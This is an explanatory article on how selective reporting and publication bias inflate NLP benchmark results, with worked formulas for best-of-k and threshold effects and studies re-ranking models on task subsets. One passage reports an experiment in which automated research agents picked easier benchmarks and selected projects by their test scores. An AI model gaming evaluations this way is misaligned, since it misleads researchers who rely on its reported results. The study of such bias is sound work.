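# Selective reporting and publication bias in applied NLP benchmarks: how missing results hide weak performance

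## What it means for a benchmark result to be missing

Natural language processing (NLP) is the part of computer science that deals with human language. It covers tasks such as translation, question answering and sentiment classification and, more recently, large language models that do all of these. The field measures progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test data with fixed scoring rules. Most of the influential ones combine many tests. Researchers can publish a new system's scores on some of the tests and leave out the rest. If they mostly leave out the tests where the system did badly, the published scores overstate its performance, and a reader who pools many such papers will overestimate the performance of the whole field. Medical researchers have long studied this problem under the names selective reporting and publication bias. In NLP, it is easy to find which results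 are missing but much harder to find out why.

### How a benchmark produces a ranking

In a basic benchmark, organisers split a body of data into a training part and a test part, teams fit their systems on the training part, and everyone compares accuracy on the test part. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) traces this convention to the US defence research agency DARPA, which adopted it in the late 1980s.

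Modern benchmarks have many components, which are parts that each yield their own score, such as a task, a dataset, a language or a split (a portion of the data reserved for a purpose such as testing). GLUE, a well-known suite from 2018, has nine English tasks. Each component has one or more metrics, which are rules for turning a system's outputs into a number. Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. F1 combines the share of flagged items that are correct with the share of correct items that are flagged. BLEU measures how far the word sequences in a machine translation overlap with those in a human one. The scoring rule can greatly change the result. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports that the model Gemma-4 scored 45.7% on a cybersecurity benchmark when evaluators extracted its answers from generated text, and 86.6% when they looked at the probabilities it assigned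 to the answer options.

Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation*, describe the general set-up as $N$ systems on $T$ tasks, each task with its own metric. The aim is a ranking of the systems, and the usual way to get one is to average. If $s_{n,t}$ is the score of system $n$ on task $t$, the ranking follows

$$\bar{s}_n = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_{n,t}.$$

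According to *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026), GLUE, its successor SuperGLUE and the exam-style benchmark MMLU all use the arithmetic mean by default, although critics say it is sensitive to outliers and adds up scores that may not be comparable. The mean also depends on what is averaged. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) averages the benchmark LiveBench over individual tasks, which gives more weight to categories with more tasks, so its result is a different quantity from the official leaderboard score.

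A new system's average score means little until someone compares it with that of an earlier system, the baseline. The most demanding baseline is the state of the art (SOTA), the best published score. The margin is the new system's score minus the baseline's. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) points out that authors typically choose the baselines, usually re-score them themselves, and can choose which benchmarks to report.

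An invented example shows how much the last of these freedoms can do.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Task 6 | Mean, all six | Mean, tasks 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90 | 85 | 80 | 75 | 60 | 50 | 73.3 | 85.0 |
| Baseline | 84 | 82 | 79 | 77 | 70 | 66 | 76.3 | 81.7 |
| Margin | +6 | +3 | +1 | −2 | −10 | −16 | −3.0 | +3.3 |

Over all six tasks, system A loses to the baseline by 3.0 points. If a paper reports only the first three tasks, A wins by 3.3 points, even though every number in the paper is correct. A reader who mistakenly compares A's three-task mean of 85.0 with the baseline's six-task mean of 76.3 would see an even larger apparent win of 8.7 points. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* lists this kind of comparison, which treats scores from different sets of items as if they measured the same thing, as an aggregation failure.

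### Selective reporting, publication bias and the score matrix

Selective reporting means running several evaluations, or being able to run them, and then publishing a subset chosen with knowledge of the results. Publication bias concerns whole studies, which are more likely to be published when their results are favourable. If the researchers working on A saw the 3.0-point loss and abandoned the project, that would contribute to publication bias, and readers would have no paper in which to notice the missing result.

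The distinction between an unpublished study and a result omitted from a published one comes from medicine. *ROB-ME*, a tool by Page, Sterne and colleagues for judging the risk of bias from missing evidence, illustrates it with a trial of steroid injections for shoulder pain. If the injections improved strength but not pain or function, the investigators might never submit the study, or they might publish it without the pain and function results. *ROB-ME* separately treats the related practice of measuring pain with two instruments and publishing only the better result. The NLP equivalent is to compute both accuracy and F1 and report only whichever looks better. This is also selective reporting, but a search for missing tasks will not catch it because the task has a score.

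Their tool is for meta-analysis, the statistical synthesis of results from many studies of the same question. It is based on the principle that a synthesis is biased when the available evidence differs systematically from the missing evidence. The amount of missing evidence therefore doesn't determine by itself whether a synthesis is biased. Half of all results could be missing without biasing it, provided they resemble the published ones.

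The evidence can be laid out as a score matrix, with systems as rows, benchmark components as columns, and reported scores in the cells. The table above is a small matrix with no gaps, but real ones are mostly empty. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores for 188 language models on 316 benchmarks, treating each whole benchmark as one column. In May 2026, they had scores for 4,493 of 59,408 cells, or 7.6%. Their August update had 8,713 scores for 283 models and 712 benchmarks, filling about 4% of the cells. The share of filled cells also varies with who does the testing. In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) found scores in 10.3% of the cells in a matrix of developer-reported results, compared with 64.2% in the matrix of the outside evaluator Artificial Analysis, though the latter has only 14 columns.

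An empty cell in a results table can mean several things. *HandWorldBench* (2026), a video benchmark from outside NLP, keeps separate records for a measured zero, a missing prediction that counts as a penalty, missing reference data, a test that does not apply to the model, annotation still in progress, and a crashed run. In an ordinary results table, a dash could mean almost any of these, or that the authors chose not to print a number they have.

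### Three kinds of missingness

Statisticians classify missing data by what the chance of being missing depends on. Donald Rubin devised this scheme, and *Two-stage maximum likelihood approach for item-level missing data in regression* states it compactly. For benchmarks, let $s$ be the score a system would get if tested, let $r = 1$ if that score is published and $0$ if not, and let $x$ be everything the reader can see, such as the system's size, release date and other published scores.

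Scores are missing completely at random when $P(r=1 \mid s, x) = P(r=1)$, meaning that neither the score nor anything visible affects the chance of a gap. Evaluators sometimes arrange this on purpose. *CollabEval* (2026) runs each new model on a random subset of the test prompts to save money. It can also happen by accident. Kearns found that 181 of the 4,576 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, lacked complete results, and saw no relationship between the gaps and model size, publication date or overall performance. This suggests the gaps were random, but the check could only use visible data, so the missing scores might still have been unusual. Random gaps do not distort results on average, but they can mislead in a single case. Of the 20 ways to pick three of the six tasks in the table, 4 put A ahead, even though A's average margin across all 20 is the true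 −3.0.

Scores are missing at random when $P(r=1 \mid s, x) = P(r=1 \mid x)$. As Bhaskaran and Smeeth (2014) explain in *What is the difference between missing completely at random and missing at random?*, the missing values may differ systematically from the observed ones, but other observed variables explain the whole difference. For example, teams with large models might skip a task made of very long documents because each run is expensive, and their decision might depend only on model size. If large models tend to do better, the published average on this task is too low. But among models of the same size, published and unpublished scores have the same distribution, so a reader who knows the sizes can correct the average.

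In the remaining case, the chance that a score is missing depends on the score itself, even after accounting for everything the reader can see: $P(r=1 \mid s, x) \neq P(r=1 \mid x)$. Statisticians call this "missing not at random"; a plainer name is outcome-dependent missingness. The six-task table becomes an example if the rule is to report A's score only on tasks where A beats the baseline. Tasks 4 to 6 then disappear, and A's remaining scores of 90, 85 and 80 give no indication that it scored 50 on one of them.

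This kind is the hardest to repair because the analyst has to model how the data went missing in each case. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) compares methods for filling in missing table entries, using 42 datasets and eleven ways of deleting entries. Two of these ways, censoring and polarization, are outcome-dependent and account for much of every method's overall error. In *On the bias of complete‐ and shifting‐case meta‐regressions with missing covariates*, Schauer, Lee and colleagues (2022) found that the bias depended more on the precise mechanism than on which of Rubin's categories it belonged to, although they studied gaps in the descriptions of studies rather than in their results.

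The value of a robustness check depends on its assumption about which results are missing. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026), which rates the quality of benchmarks, simulates incomplete reporting by deleting models at random. A rating that passes this test is robust to random gaps, but it could still fail if developers withhold their worst scores.

Outcome-dependent missingness is broader than selective reporting. A team may skip a Swahili test because it suspects its system is poor at Swahili, or a program may crash on the long inputs it would have handled badly. In both cases, low scores go missing more often than high ones, even though nobody looked at a result and decided to hide it.

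### Innocent reasons for a gap

Nobody runs 712 benchmarks on every model, so most of the empty cells in a large matrix must have dull explanations. The common ones are these:

- Evaluation costs money and time. Zeng and Papailiopoulos put the cost of evaluations at up to thousands of dollars and several days. Himmi and colleagues add the expense of re-running other people's systems as baselines.
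- Licences or privacy rules can keep a team away from a dataset. Companies also hold in-house test sets that no outsider can use.
- Some test items are broken, with ambiguous questions or wrong answer keys. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) removed faulty tasks from five benchmarks and found that removing even the worst alone moved scores enough to matter for rankings. A team might reasonably skip a component it believes to be faulty.
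- A benchmark saturates when all strong systems score near the ceiling, and one more score of 97% says little about a new one. The Open LLM Leaderboard stopped taking submissions in March 2025 because its creators considered it obsolete, so later models have no entry there.
- Test items may have leaked into a system's training data. This is contamination, and the score then partly measures memory. Leaving it out can be the more honest choice.
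- The benchmark may not have existed when the authors wrote their paper.
- Conference papers have page limits, and a table with forty rows and ten systems may not fit.

The authors may have left out A's results on tasks 4 to 6 because they ran out of money after running three tasks in an arbitrary order, because they lacked a licence for the other three, or because they ran all six and dropped the three they lost. The published table is identical in all three cases, so a gap alone cannot show intent.

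Leaving out a result for a legitimate reason can still bias which results get reported. A team with a bad score has more reason to look for broken test items than a team with a good one. Even if the items it finds really are broken, the omission still depends on the score.

Careful investigators tend to avoid accusing anyone of hiding results. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports on chemical and biological risk tests with a reporting checklist. It suggests that items may be missing because developers did not think them important at the time or were discouraged by some practical constraint. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed research that uses machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow. They had far more evidence than a few blank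 cells in a table, but still wrote that "we do not have proof – only evidence" that reporting biases are hiding negative results. They explain these biases partly by good intentions, since researchers who want to find out where machine learning is useful are less interested in reporting where it is not.

### Why omission is easier to see on a shared benchmark

A reader can notice that a result is missing only if they know it should have been reported. In most sciences, finding that out takes investigation. EQUATOR Network's *Reporting bias assessment*, a guide for people writing medical reviews, quotes a review team that compared the outcomes listed in each trial's protocol with those in the published article. When the team couldn't get a protocol, they compared the article's methods section with its results section, which can't reveal an outcome omitted from both.

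A shared benchmark makes missing results easier to identify. Its makers publish the full list of components and metrics, so anyone can compare a paper's results table with the list and name what is absent. BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, has 23 components. Kearns could therefore name the four that did not have scores for all models on the Open LLM Leaderboard: Dyck languages, multi-step arithmetic, translation error detection and word sorting. The test data are often public too, so an outsider can run the missing test. McGreivy and Hakim recommend that their own field adopt shared challenge problems, partly because clear evaluation metrics leave less room for selective reporting.

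A public task list reveals missing results only within a single benchmark. If a paper reports five of GLUE's nine tasks, readers can see that four are missing. But there is no comparable list of the benchmarks a paper ought to use, so an author can try GLUE, dislike the result and report a different benchmark in full without leaving a visible gap. A task list also does not help readers detect studies that were never published.

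## How leaving out results raises a reported score

Authors can leave out tasks, metrics, data splits, training runs or a whole study. In simple cases, one can use probability theory to calculate how much these omissions raise the published average.

### The routes

Critics of machine learning evaluation have borrowed the term "questionable research practices" from psychology for bad practices that fall short of fraud, and they sort most of these practices into three families. Contamination is any influence of the test data on a model. Cherrypicking means choosing runs and settings that make one's own system look good. Misreporting means describing a system or its results misleadingly. One form of cherrypicking, "hacking", is choosing a benchmark, prompt or other shared setting after seeing the results. Another, "nerfing", is weakening competing systems, for example by putting less effort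 into tuning a baseline. Most selective reporting is hacking, while publication bias counts as misreporting, under the name "file drawer".

The simplest way to raise a reported score is to leave out the parts of a benchmark where the model did badly, which is called subset hacking. For example, a team might test a question-answering model in eleven languages, lose to the baseline in Swahili, Telugu and Bengali, and publish results for only the other eight. Researchers can do the same with whole benchmarks. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) warns that when several benchmarks are available, researchers may pick the ones on which their models happen to do best. Something like this may have happened in research on feature selection, the choice of which input variables to give a model. In the papers covered by *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (2026), new methods won between 33.3%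 and 100% of their comparisons, and the win rate fell as the number of datasets or baselines rose. Leaving out unfavorable results would produce that pattern, but so would chance, because win rates vary more when there are few datasets, and reviewers may have accepted only the papers whose rates were high by luck.

Researchers can also leave out a metric. For example, a translation team might compute BLEU and a metric trained to predict human ratings, find that its system improves on BLEU but gets worse on the other, and report only BLEU.

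A team can raise its reported score without deleting any results by changing the headline metric. Suppose a team building a hate-speech classifier planned to lead with macro-F1, which averages F1 over the classes and so gives rare classes as much weight as common ones. The classifier misses most of the rare class, so the team leads with accuracy and moves macro-F1 to an appendix. Anyone who collects one number per paper will then record the more flattering accuracy score. *Data Leakage and Redundancy in the LIT-PCBA Benchmark* (2025) describes a case from drug discovery. One type of model seemed to have an advantage, but it disappeared when the mean and the median were shown together on a normalised scale. Which model won depended entirely on which of the two statistics a reader saw.

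Authors can also report results on the development set instead of the test set. They use the development set for tuning, such as choosing a learning rate or deciding when to stop training, and should leave the test set untouched until the end. A team that tries twenty settings and reports the winner's development score is reporting the highest of twenty scores. There can be an innocent reason for this. GLUE's organisers publish the development answers but keep the test answers private, so a team has to submit predictions to a website to get test scores.

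Gencoglu, van Gils and colleagues (2019), in *HARK Side of Deep Learning*, suspect that most researchers tune on the test set itself, because a score below the state of the art has little chance of being published. Their main evidence is that several image models lost 4–15% in accuracy when other researchers tested them on a new test set for CIFAR-10, a widely used image collection. But they also cite later work that attributed a similar drop on a larger collection to slightly harder images, so the drop alone doesn't prove overuse of the test set.

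Reporting only the best seed, prompt or variant leaves no visible gap in the results. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. A team might fine-tune a sentiment classifier with ten seeds and report only the top score, or try twenty wordings of a prompt and report only the one that worked. Gencoglu and colleagues cite a study by Reimers and Gurevych in which changing only the seed made statistically significant differences to the performance of state-of-the-art methods. *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework* (2025) objects to self-reported benchmarks because authors can retrain until they get a good score.

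Finally, a team may publish nothing. For example, it may try a new training objective for a parser, find it no better than the old one, and move on. A second team may then spend months on the same objective.

### Why authors have reason to omit

Most NLP papers go through conference review, where reviewers have only a few hours for each. Rogers and Augenstein (2020), in *What Can We Do to Improve Peer Review in NLP?*, argue that reviewers face an impossible task, ranking very different kinds of work on one scale, and so fall back on shortcuts. One of the easiest is to check whether a paper beats the state of the art (SOTA). *Reviewing Advice*, written for the 2021 annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), acknowledged that some reviewers at earlier conferences had given low scores to any system that fell short of the state of the art. The guidelines for ACL Rolling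 Review, the shared reviewing system for the major NLP conferences, now list both "not SOTA" and "the results are negative" among poor grounds for criticism, and state that "SOTA results are neither necessary nor sufficient for a scientific contribution".

It is hard to tell how often reviewers still fault a paper for not being state of the art. ACL 2023 let authors flag bad reviews, and Rogers, Karpinska and colleagues (2023) counted the complaints in *Program Chairs' Report on Peer Review at ACL 2023*. The most common complaint was that the reviewer had relied on a shortcut, which authors reported for 678 reviews (5.38% of the total). That category includes "not novel", "not surprising" and "too simple" as well as "not SOTA", so complaints about the state of the art alone must be rarer. Comments from the chairs who handled the complaints also suggested that many were not fully justified.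 But an author who has already removed the losing results will not get this criticism, so a count of complaints can't measure how much the fear of it shapes papers.

Reviewers also press authors to report more results. In *LazyReview A Dataset for Uncovering Lazy Thinking in NLP Peer Reviews*, Purkayastha, Li and colleagues (2025) had experts label 500 passages from reviews, and the most frequent shortcut was asking for extra experiments without giving a reason. Such a request might force an author to fill a gap, but ACL Rolling Review discourages it unless the reviewer can explain why the paper's claim depends on the experiment. This rule is fair to authors, though it requires a reviewer to notice the gap and argue that it matters. Reviewers have less and less time to do that. ACL Rolling Review (2026) received about 17,000 submissions in May 2026 and says that submissions are growing far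 faster than the supply of reviewers.

Few outlets publish negative results. Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, a call for more negative results in machine learning, list an online journal for negative results in NLP that had seen little activity in recent years, a workshop on insights from negative results in NLP, and a workshop at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. They admit that reviewers have rejected some of their own papers for uncompetitive results, so they have an interest in the matter. They say a paper has a reasonable chance of acceptance if it shows that a famous method fails, but very little if the failed method is a new one it proposes. If they are right, the literature is missing the results needed to estimate how often new ideas help.

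Gencoglu and colleagues think it is hard to divide the blame between authors and editors. Authors hold back negative results, sometimes even from papers with a positive main finding because they fear the failures will devalue it. But they may do this because they know what editors prefer.

### The best of several tries

Suppose a team has $k$ variants of a system, all equally good, with true accuracy $\mu$. Each measured score is off by some random amount with standard deviation $\sigma$, because the test set is a finite sample of questions. Write variant $i$'s score as $S_i = \mu + \sigma Z_i$, where $Z_i$ is a draw from the standard normal distribution. Each score is right on average. But the team reports the largest, and

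$$\mathbb{E}[\max_i S_i] = \mu + \sigma\, m_k ,$$

where $m_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ standard normal draws. This is the winner's curse: a score picked for being the highest tends to overstate true performance. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives an exact integral for the expected value of the $r$-th largest of $k$ independent draws:

$$E(r,k) = \frac{k!}{(r-1)!\,(k-r)!}\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\bigl(1-\Phi(x)\bigr)^{r-1}\,\Phi(x)^{k-r}\,\varphi(x)\,dx .$$

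Here $\varphi$ is the bell curve and $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a draw falls below $x$. The integral covers every value $x$ that the $r$-th largest draw could take, with $r-1$ draws above it and $k-r$ below. Setting $r=1$ gives $m_k$, which is 0.56 for two tries, 0.85 for three, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty. *Optimizer's curse* recounts how Smith and Winkler used the three-try case in 2006 to introduce the same effect in business decisions. They imagined choosing among three options, all truly worth zero, and showed that the one with the highest estimate would look 0.85 standard deviations better than it was.

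Those figures assume independent errors, and variants of one system don't have independent errors. They answer the same test questions and mostly get the same ones right, so an easy sample of questions lifts them all together. Suppose every pair of scores has correlation $\rho$. *The graph alignment problem* (2024), a work on matching networks, contains the step needed here, which is to split each draw into a shared part and an individual part:

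$$Z_i = \sqrt{\rho}\,\xi_0 + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\xi_i ,$$

with all the $\xi$ independent and standard normal. The shared part $\xi_0$ is the same for every variant, so it has no influence on which one wins, and it averages zero. Only the individual parts compete, and the expected gain is

$$\sigma\, m_k \sqrt{1-\rho}.$$

At a correlation of 0.75 the gain halves, and at 0.96 only a fifth of it is left.

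If the true accuracy is 80%, the standard deviation of the score on $n$ questions is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / n}$. Reporting the best of ten equally good variants then raises the score by the following number of accuracy points on average.

| Test questions | Standard deviation of one score | Gain, correlation 0 | Gain, correlation 0.75 | Gain, correlation 0.96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 2.5 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
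| 1,000 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The effect is serious on a small test set with rather different variants, and trivial on a large one with near-identical variants. The table doesn't account for the fact that some seeds produce better weights than others, and a bigger test set doesn't remove that part of the spread. If a team releases the weights from its best run, some of the extra score is real. But if the paper's claim is about the training method, the next user should expect the average score, because they will run it with a new seed.

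McLatchie and Vehtari (2023), in *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics*, tested this kind of reasoning by simulation. They generated 100 data points, fitted many small models that were equally useless by design, and recorded how much the best one seemed to beat a simple baseline. They repeated this 100 times for each number of candidates. The average apparent gain closely matched their formula, which uses an approximation of $m_k$ that is slightly too high (1.64 for ten candidates, when the exact value is 1.54).

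They then let one candidate be truly better than the rest. With 100 candidates, the best score was unreliable until that candidate's advantage became fairly large, after which it won consistently and the bias faded. With only two candidates, they consider the bias negligible in most cases. The bias is therefore worst when systems perform similarly, as they usually do on mature benchmarks.

The winner's curse in one paper also encourages it in the next. The published state of the art is often the best of several tries. If a later team copies that score from the earlier paper and tests an equally good system once, its own score will be lower, on average, by the amount luck added to the earlier one. To match the published score, the later team would have to make several tries too.

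### The best three tasks of six

When authors choose tasks, the quantity that matters is the margin over the baseline on each task. Suppose that a new system is no better than the baseline on any of six tasks, and that the six measured margins are independent with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected values of the three largest, from Cook's integral, are 1.27, 0.64 and 0.20 standard deviations, so a paper that reports only those three tasks will show an average margin of

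$$\frac{1.27 + 0.64 + 0.20}{3}\,\sigma \approx 0.70\,\sigma .$$

If each task has 500 questions and both systems score 80% with independent errors, $\sigma$ is about 2.5 points and the false gain is about 1.8 points. The usual error bar for an average of three margins gives little protection because it would be $\sigma/\sqrt{3}$, or $0.58\,\sigma$, which is smaller than the false gain.

Dropping only the worst of the six tasks has a smaller effect, raising the average by $0.25\,\sigma$. The effect is larger when there are more tasks to choose from. The best three of ten average $1.07\,\sigma$, and the best three of twenty average $1.47\,\sigma$. If the margins are equally correlated, because a system that does well on one task tends to do well on the others, these figures are again multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. Selecting tasks therefore raises the score little when they all measure much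 the same thing.

So far the margins have differed only by chance. In practice a system may be good at sentiment classification and bad at long documents, and then $\sigma$ has to include the true spread between tasks as well as the measurement error. In the invented six-task table, the best three margins averaged 6.3 points more than all six, about three quarters of the standard deviation among the margins. If such differences are real, a reader who re-runs the three reported tasks will confirm every score. Larger test sets won't help, because the scores are already accurate and the error comes from treating three tasks as representative of all six.

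### Publishing only above a threshold

Now suppose that each team tests one method once, and that a paper appears only if its margin $M$ exceeds some threshold $c$. Let the true gain be $\mu$, let $M = \mu + \sigma Z$, and write $a = (c-\mu)/\sigma$ for the threshold in standard deviations from the true gain. A paper appears when $Z > a$, which has probability $1-\Phi(a)$. The average of $Z$ among published papers is

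$$\mathbb{E}[Z \mid Z>a] = \frac{\int_a^\infty z\,\varphi(z)\,dz}{1-\Phi(a)} = \frac{\varphi(a)}{1-\Phi(a)} ,$$

because the derivative of $\varphi(z)$ is $-z\,\varphi(z)$, so the integral comes to $\varphi(a)$. The average published margin is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[M \mid M>c] = \mu + \sigma\,\frac{\varphi(a)}{1-\Phi(a)} .$$

If a method has no true gain and its results are published only when the measured gain is positive, then $\mu$, $c$ and $a$ are all zero. In this case $\varphi(0) = 0.399$, half of all attempts are published, and the average published gain is $0.399/0.5 \approx 0.80$ standard deviations. The next table keeps the threshold at zero and varies the true gain, with everything in units of $\sigma$.

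| True gain | Share of attempts published | Average published margin | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16% | +0.53 | 1.53 |
| 0 | 50% | +0.80 | 0.80 |
| +1 | 84% | +1.29 | 0.29 |
| +2 | 98% | +2.06 | 0.06 |

The filter removes few papers about methods that work, so the literature describes them fairly accurately. The filter mainly distorts the results reported for useless and harmful methods. A method that makes systems worse by one standard deviation still looks like an improvement in every published paper about it. The overstatement is proportional to $\sigma$, so it is larger in points in fields with small test sets.

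A stricter threshold keeps out more useless methods but exaggerates the gains of those that get through. If papers appear only when the margin is statistically significant at the one-sided 5% level, the threshold $c$ is $1.64\,\sigma$. Only one in twenty useless methods passes, but the average reported gain among those that pass is $2.06\,\sigma$.

Requiring a new method to beat its baseline is also much less effective at screening out useless ideas when authors try several variants before they submit. Suppose that a team compares five variants with one baseline, that all six systems are equally good, and that their errors are independent and of the same size. Each system is then equally likely to score highest, so at least one variant beats the baseline five times in six. A reviewer who checks only whether the new method wins would therefore accept a variant that is no better than the baseline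 about 83% of the time.

### Selection without intent

These formulas apply whenever a result's value affects its chance of being reported, whatever the motive. Ordinary habits can create that link. A team whose score looks too low will search its code for bugs, while a team whose score looks good will start writing the paper. Both teams behave sensibly, but only the low scores get rechecked, so scores that are high by chance go into the paper unchanged.

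Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, describe testing various ideas against a benchmark and writing up the most promising as a form of "hypothesizing after results are known". This means presenting an idea reached after seeing the results as the one the researchers set out to test. They say the choice of metric or dataset can work the same way. They cite a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 67% admitted to selective reporting, and suggest a similar survey of machine learning researchers, who may behave differently.

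Researchers can observe selection under controlled conditions by testing software that does research on its own. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested two such systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, both running on language models that are now old. In one experiment, the systems had to choose four of twenty benchmarks, which had meaningless code names and secretly varied in difficulty. They were not asked to choose easy ones. When The AI Scientist v2 was given no earlier scores, 18.0% of its choices came from the easiest of five levels, close to an even spread. That share rose to 47.1% when the researchers also listed a state-of-the-art score for each benchmark, which was higher for the easier ones.

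A second experiment tested which of five candidate projects each system would carry forward. Normally the project with the best training and development scores also had the best test score. The researchers then reversed only the test scores, so that the project with the worst training and development scores had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 had never chosen that project before, but it now chose it 49% of the time because of its test score. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1% to 10%. This is the same kind of selection as in the best-of-five calculation above, with a program picking the result that looks strongest.

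Agent Laboratory also made omissions that had nothing to do with the results, which leave gaps in the record but don't raise the average score. It mostly took the first four benchmarks on the list, whatever their difficulty. In 20 runs, the instructions listed a particular one of two equally valid metrics first, and Agent Laboratory reported only that metric every time. This included ten runs in which the researchers had rigged the test data to make that metric the less flattering one.

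## Demonstrations on complete sets of results

The formulas above assume well-behaved errors and, in most cases, systems of equal quality. To see how much omission can distort real comparisons, researchers take a complete score matrix, hide some of its columns, and measure how far the resulting ranking departs from the full one. The most striking experiments of this kind come from outside NLP. In similar experiments on language benchmarks, the top-ranked system also changes, though the distortion tends to be milder.

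### A useless method with twenty wins out of twenty

The UCR archive is a collection of datasets for classifying time series, which are sequences of measurements such as heartbeat traces. Its maintainers, Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, included a short mock report about a new method named FQT in *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018). The report compares FQT with a baseline that gives each new series the label of the most similar training series, measuring similarity point by point. FQT does the same with a different measure. It has a lower error rate than the baseline on all twenty datasets shown, by 2.7 percentage points on average and 6.8 at most.

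All these numbers are real. FQT stands for "first quarter truncation", a method that drops the first quarter of every series before applying the baseline's own measure. At the time, the archive had 85 datasets. FQT lowers the error rate by at least one point on 19 of them and draws or loses on the other 66. Its losses are generally larger than its wins, and on a dataset of medical images it raises the error rate by 23 points. The twenty datasets in the mock report are the 19 wins plus one improvement of less than a point.

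Dau and colleagues concede that a real paper would have to explain the method, and readers would then see that it was silly. But they think many methods that are more plausible also do slightly better on a few datasets and much worse on most. They quote three published papers that used 22, 11 and 48 of the archive's datasets without justifying the choice. They don't accuse any of these teams of picking favourable datasets, but an outsider can't tell whether they did. Dau and colleagues approve of another team, which used only 17 datasets but explained that it chose ones with few cases because its algorithm was slow.

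From about 2006 to 2011, the archive's maintainers gave access only to people who informally pledged to test on every dataset. Some authors still tested on only a few, though not necessarily the ones on which their methods did best.

### How many methods could come first

The UCR demonstration concerns a single method. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) asked how many methods in a field could benefit in the same way. They ran thirteen forecasting methods, from simple seasonal rules to neural networks, on thirteen datasets, then ranked the methods on subsets of the datasets of each size to find those on which each method did best.

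Forecasting papers typically report three to six datasets. With three datasets chosen to favor a given method, 54% of the methods could rank first and 92% could reach the top three. With four, the shares were 46% and 77%. With six, 77% could still reach the top three, but going from three datasets to six cut the risk of wrongly naming a method as the best by about 40%. Methods with erratic results gained the most from this selection. One neural network, TCN, ranked anywhere from first to last on individual datasets, and choosing six datasets was enough to put it first overall.

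These percentages are upper limits. A method counts as a possible winner if it comes first on even one subset, and there are more than 700 ways to choose four datasets from thirteen. To find the most flattering subset, an author would have to test on every dataset and search the combinations. Roque and colleagues count both accidental and deliberate choices of unrepresentative data as "cherry-picking", so their figures don't measure dishonesty.

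Authors can get similar results without an exhaustive search. In *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021) reanalysed a comparison of thirteen methods for predicting the survival of cancer patients on 18 datasets. They considered only choices that a researcher could defend. They varied the datasets (all 18 or one of eight natural groups, such as those with many patients), the metric (two options), the way of filling in failed runs (four) and the way of averaging (four). Across the resulting 288 combinations, eight methods ranked first at least once, four others ranked as high as second, and the remaining method, which uses no information about the patient, ranked as high as third.

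No honest researcher would try all 288, so they also simulated someone who makes one choice at a time and keeps whichever option most helps a favoured method. Eight of the thirteen methods reached their best possible rank this way, and eleven needed at most two changes. The choices of metric and datasets mattered most. Although still a simulation, this is a more realistic picture of how a well-meaning team might drift towards a flattering result.

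### Re-ranking language models

Results in forecasting and survival prediction may be unusually easy to distort because the datasets differ so much. For language tasks, the classic test is *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021), which re-ranked 55 models on subsets of the eight SuperGLUE tasks. Most of the models were variants of the Transformer, the standard architecture for language models. The 70 possible sets of four tasks produced six different winners and almost 60 different orderings of the top three.

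The forecasting study also had six winners, or 46% of its thirteen methods, but on SuperGLUE the six were out of 55 models. The two shares aren't strictly comparable, because four tasks are half of SuperGLUE but less than a third of the forecasting datasets, and a larger field leaves a smaller share of models that can come first. Still, most of the 55 models couldn't win on any selection of four tasks. Dehghani and colleagues also looked more closely at a smaller group of architectures. They found that first place moved among several of them as the tasks changed, while three weak ones never reached the top five in any selection they listed. They conclude that benchmark suites filter out poor architectures quite well.

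They found more instability on Long Range Arena, a benchmark of long inputs that includes both text and images. BigBird, a Transformer variant designed to handle long inputs, won over the five tasks they analysed. The ordinary Transformer wins if an author leaves out the task of tracing paths in an image, and a third model wins if the author leaves out a task about nested lists instead. Seven of the eleven models came first on at least one combination of tasks.

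These models are old, but *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (Oh, 2026) found similar problems on current kinds of leaderboard. Oh compared the top 20 models (14 in forecasting) on each of ten leaderboards in pairs, and calculated the smallest share of tasks whose removal would reverse each pair's order. The table gives the share of pairs that an author could reverse by leaving out at most a fifth of the tasks.

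| Leaderboard | Field | Tasks | Pairs reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU | Language models | 57 | 35% |
| LiveBench | Language models | 21 | 36% |
| Open VLM | Vision and language | 29 | 41% |
| TabArena, binary | Tables of data | 30 | 59% |
| TSFM-Bench, absolute error | Forecasting | 72 | 57% |
| TSFM-Bench, squared error | Forecasting | 72 | 75% |

Comparisons on the language suites are harder to reverse than those on the forecasting suites, but an author could still reverse more than a third of the comparisons among leading language models. On HELM MMLU, comparisons among the ten best models failed Oh's checks more often than comparisons among a wider group, and the top two models were only 0.08% apart.

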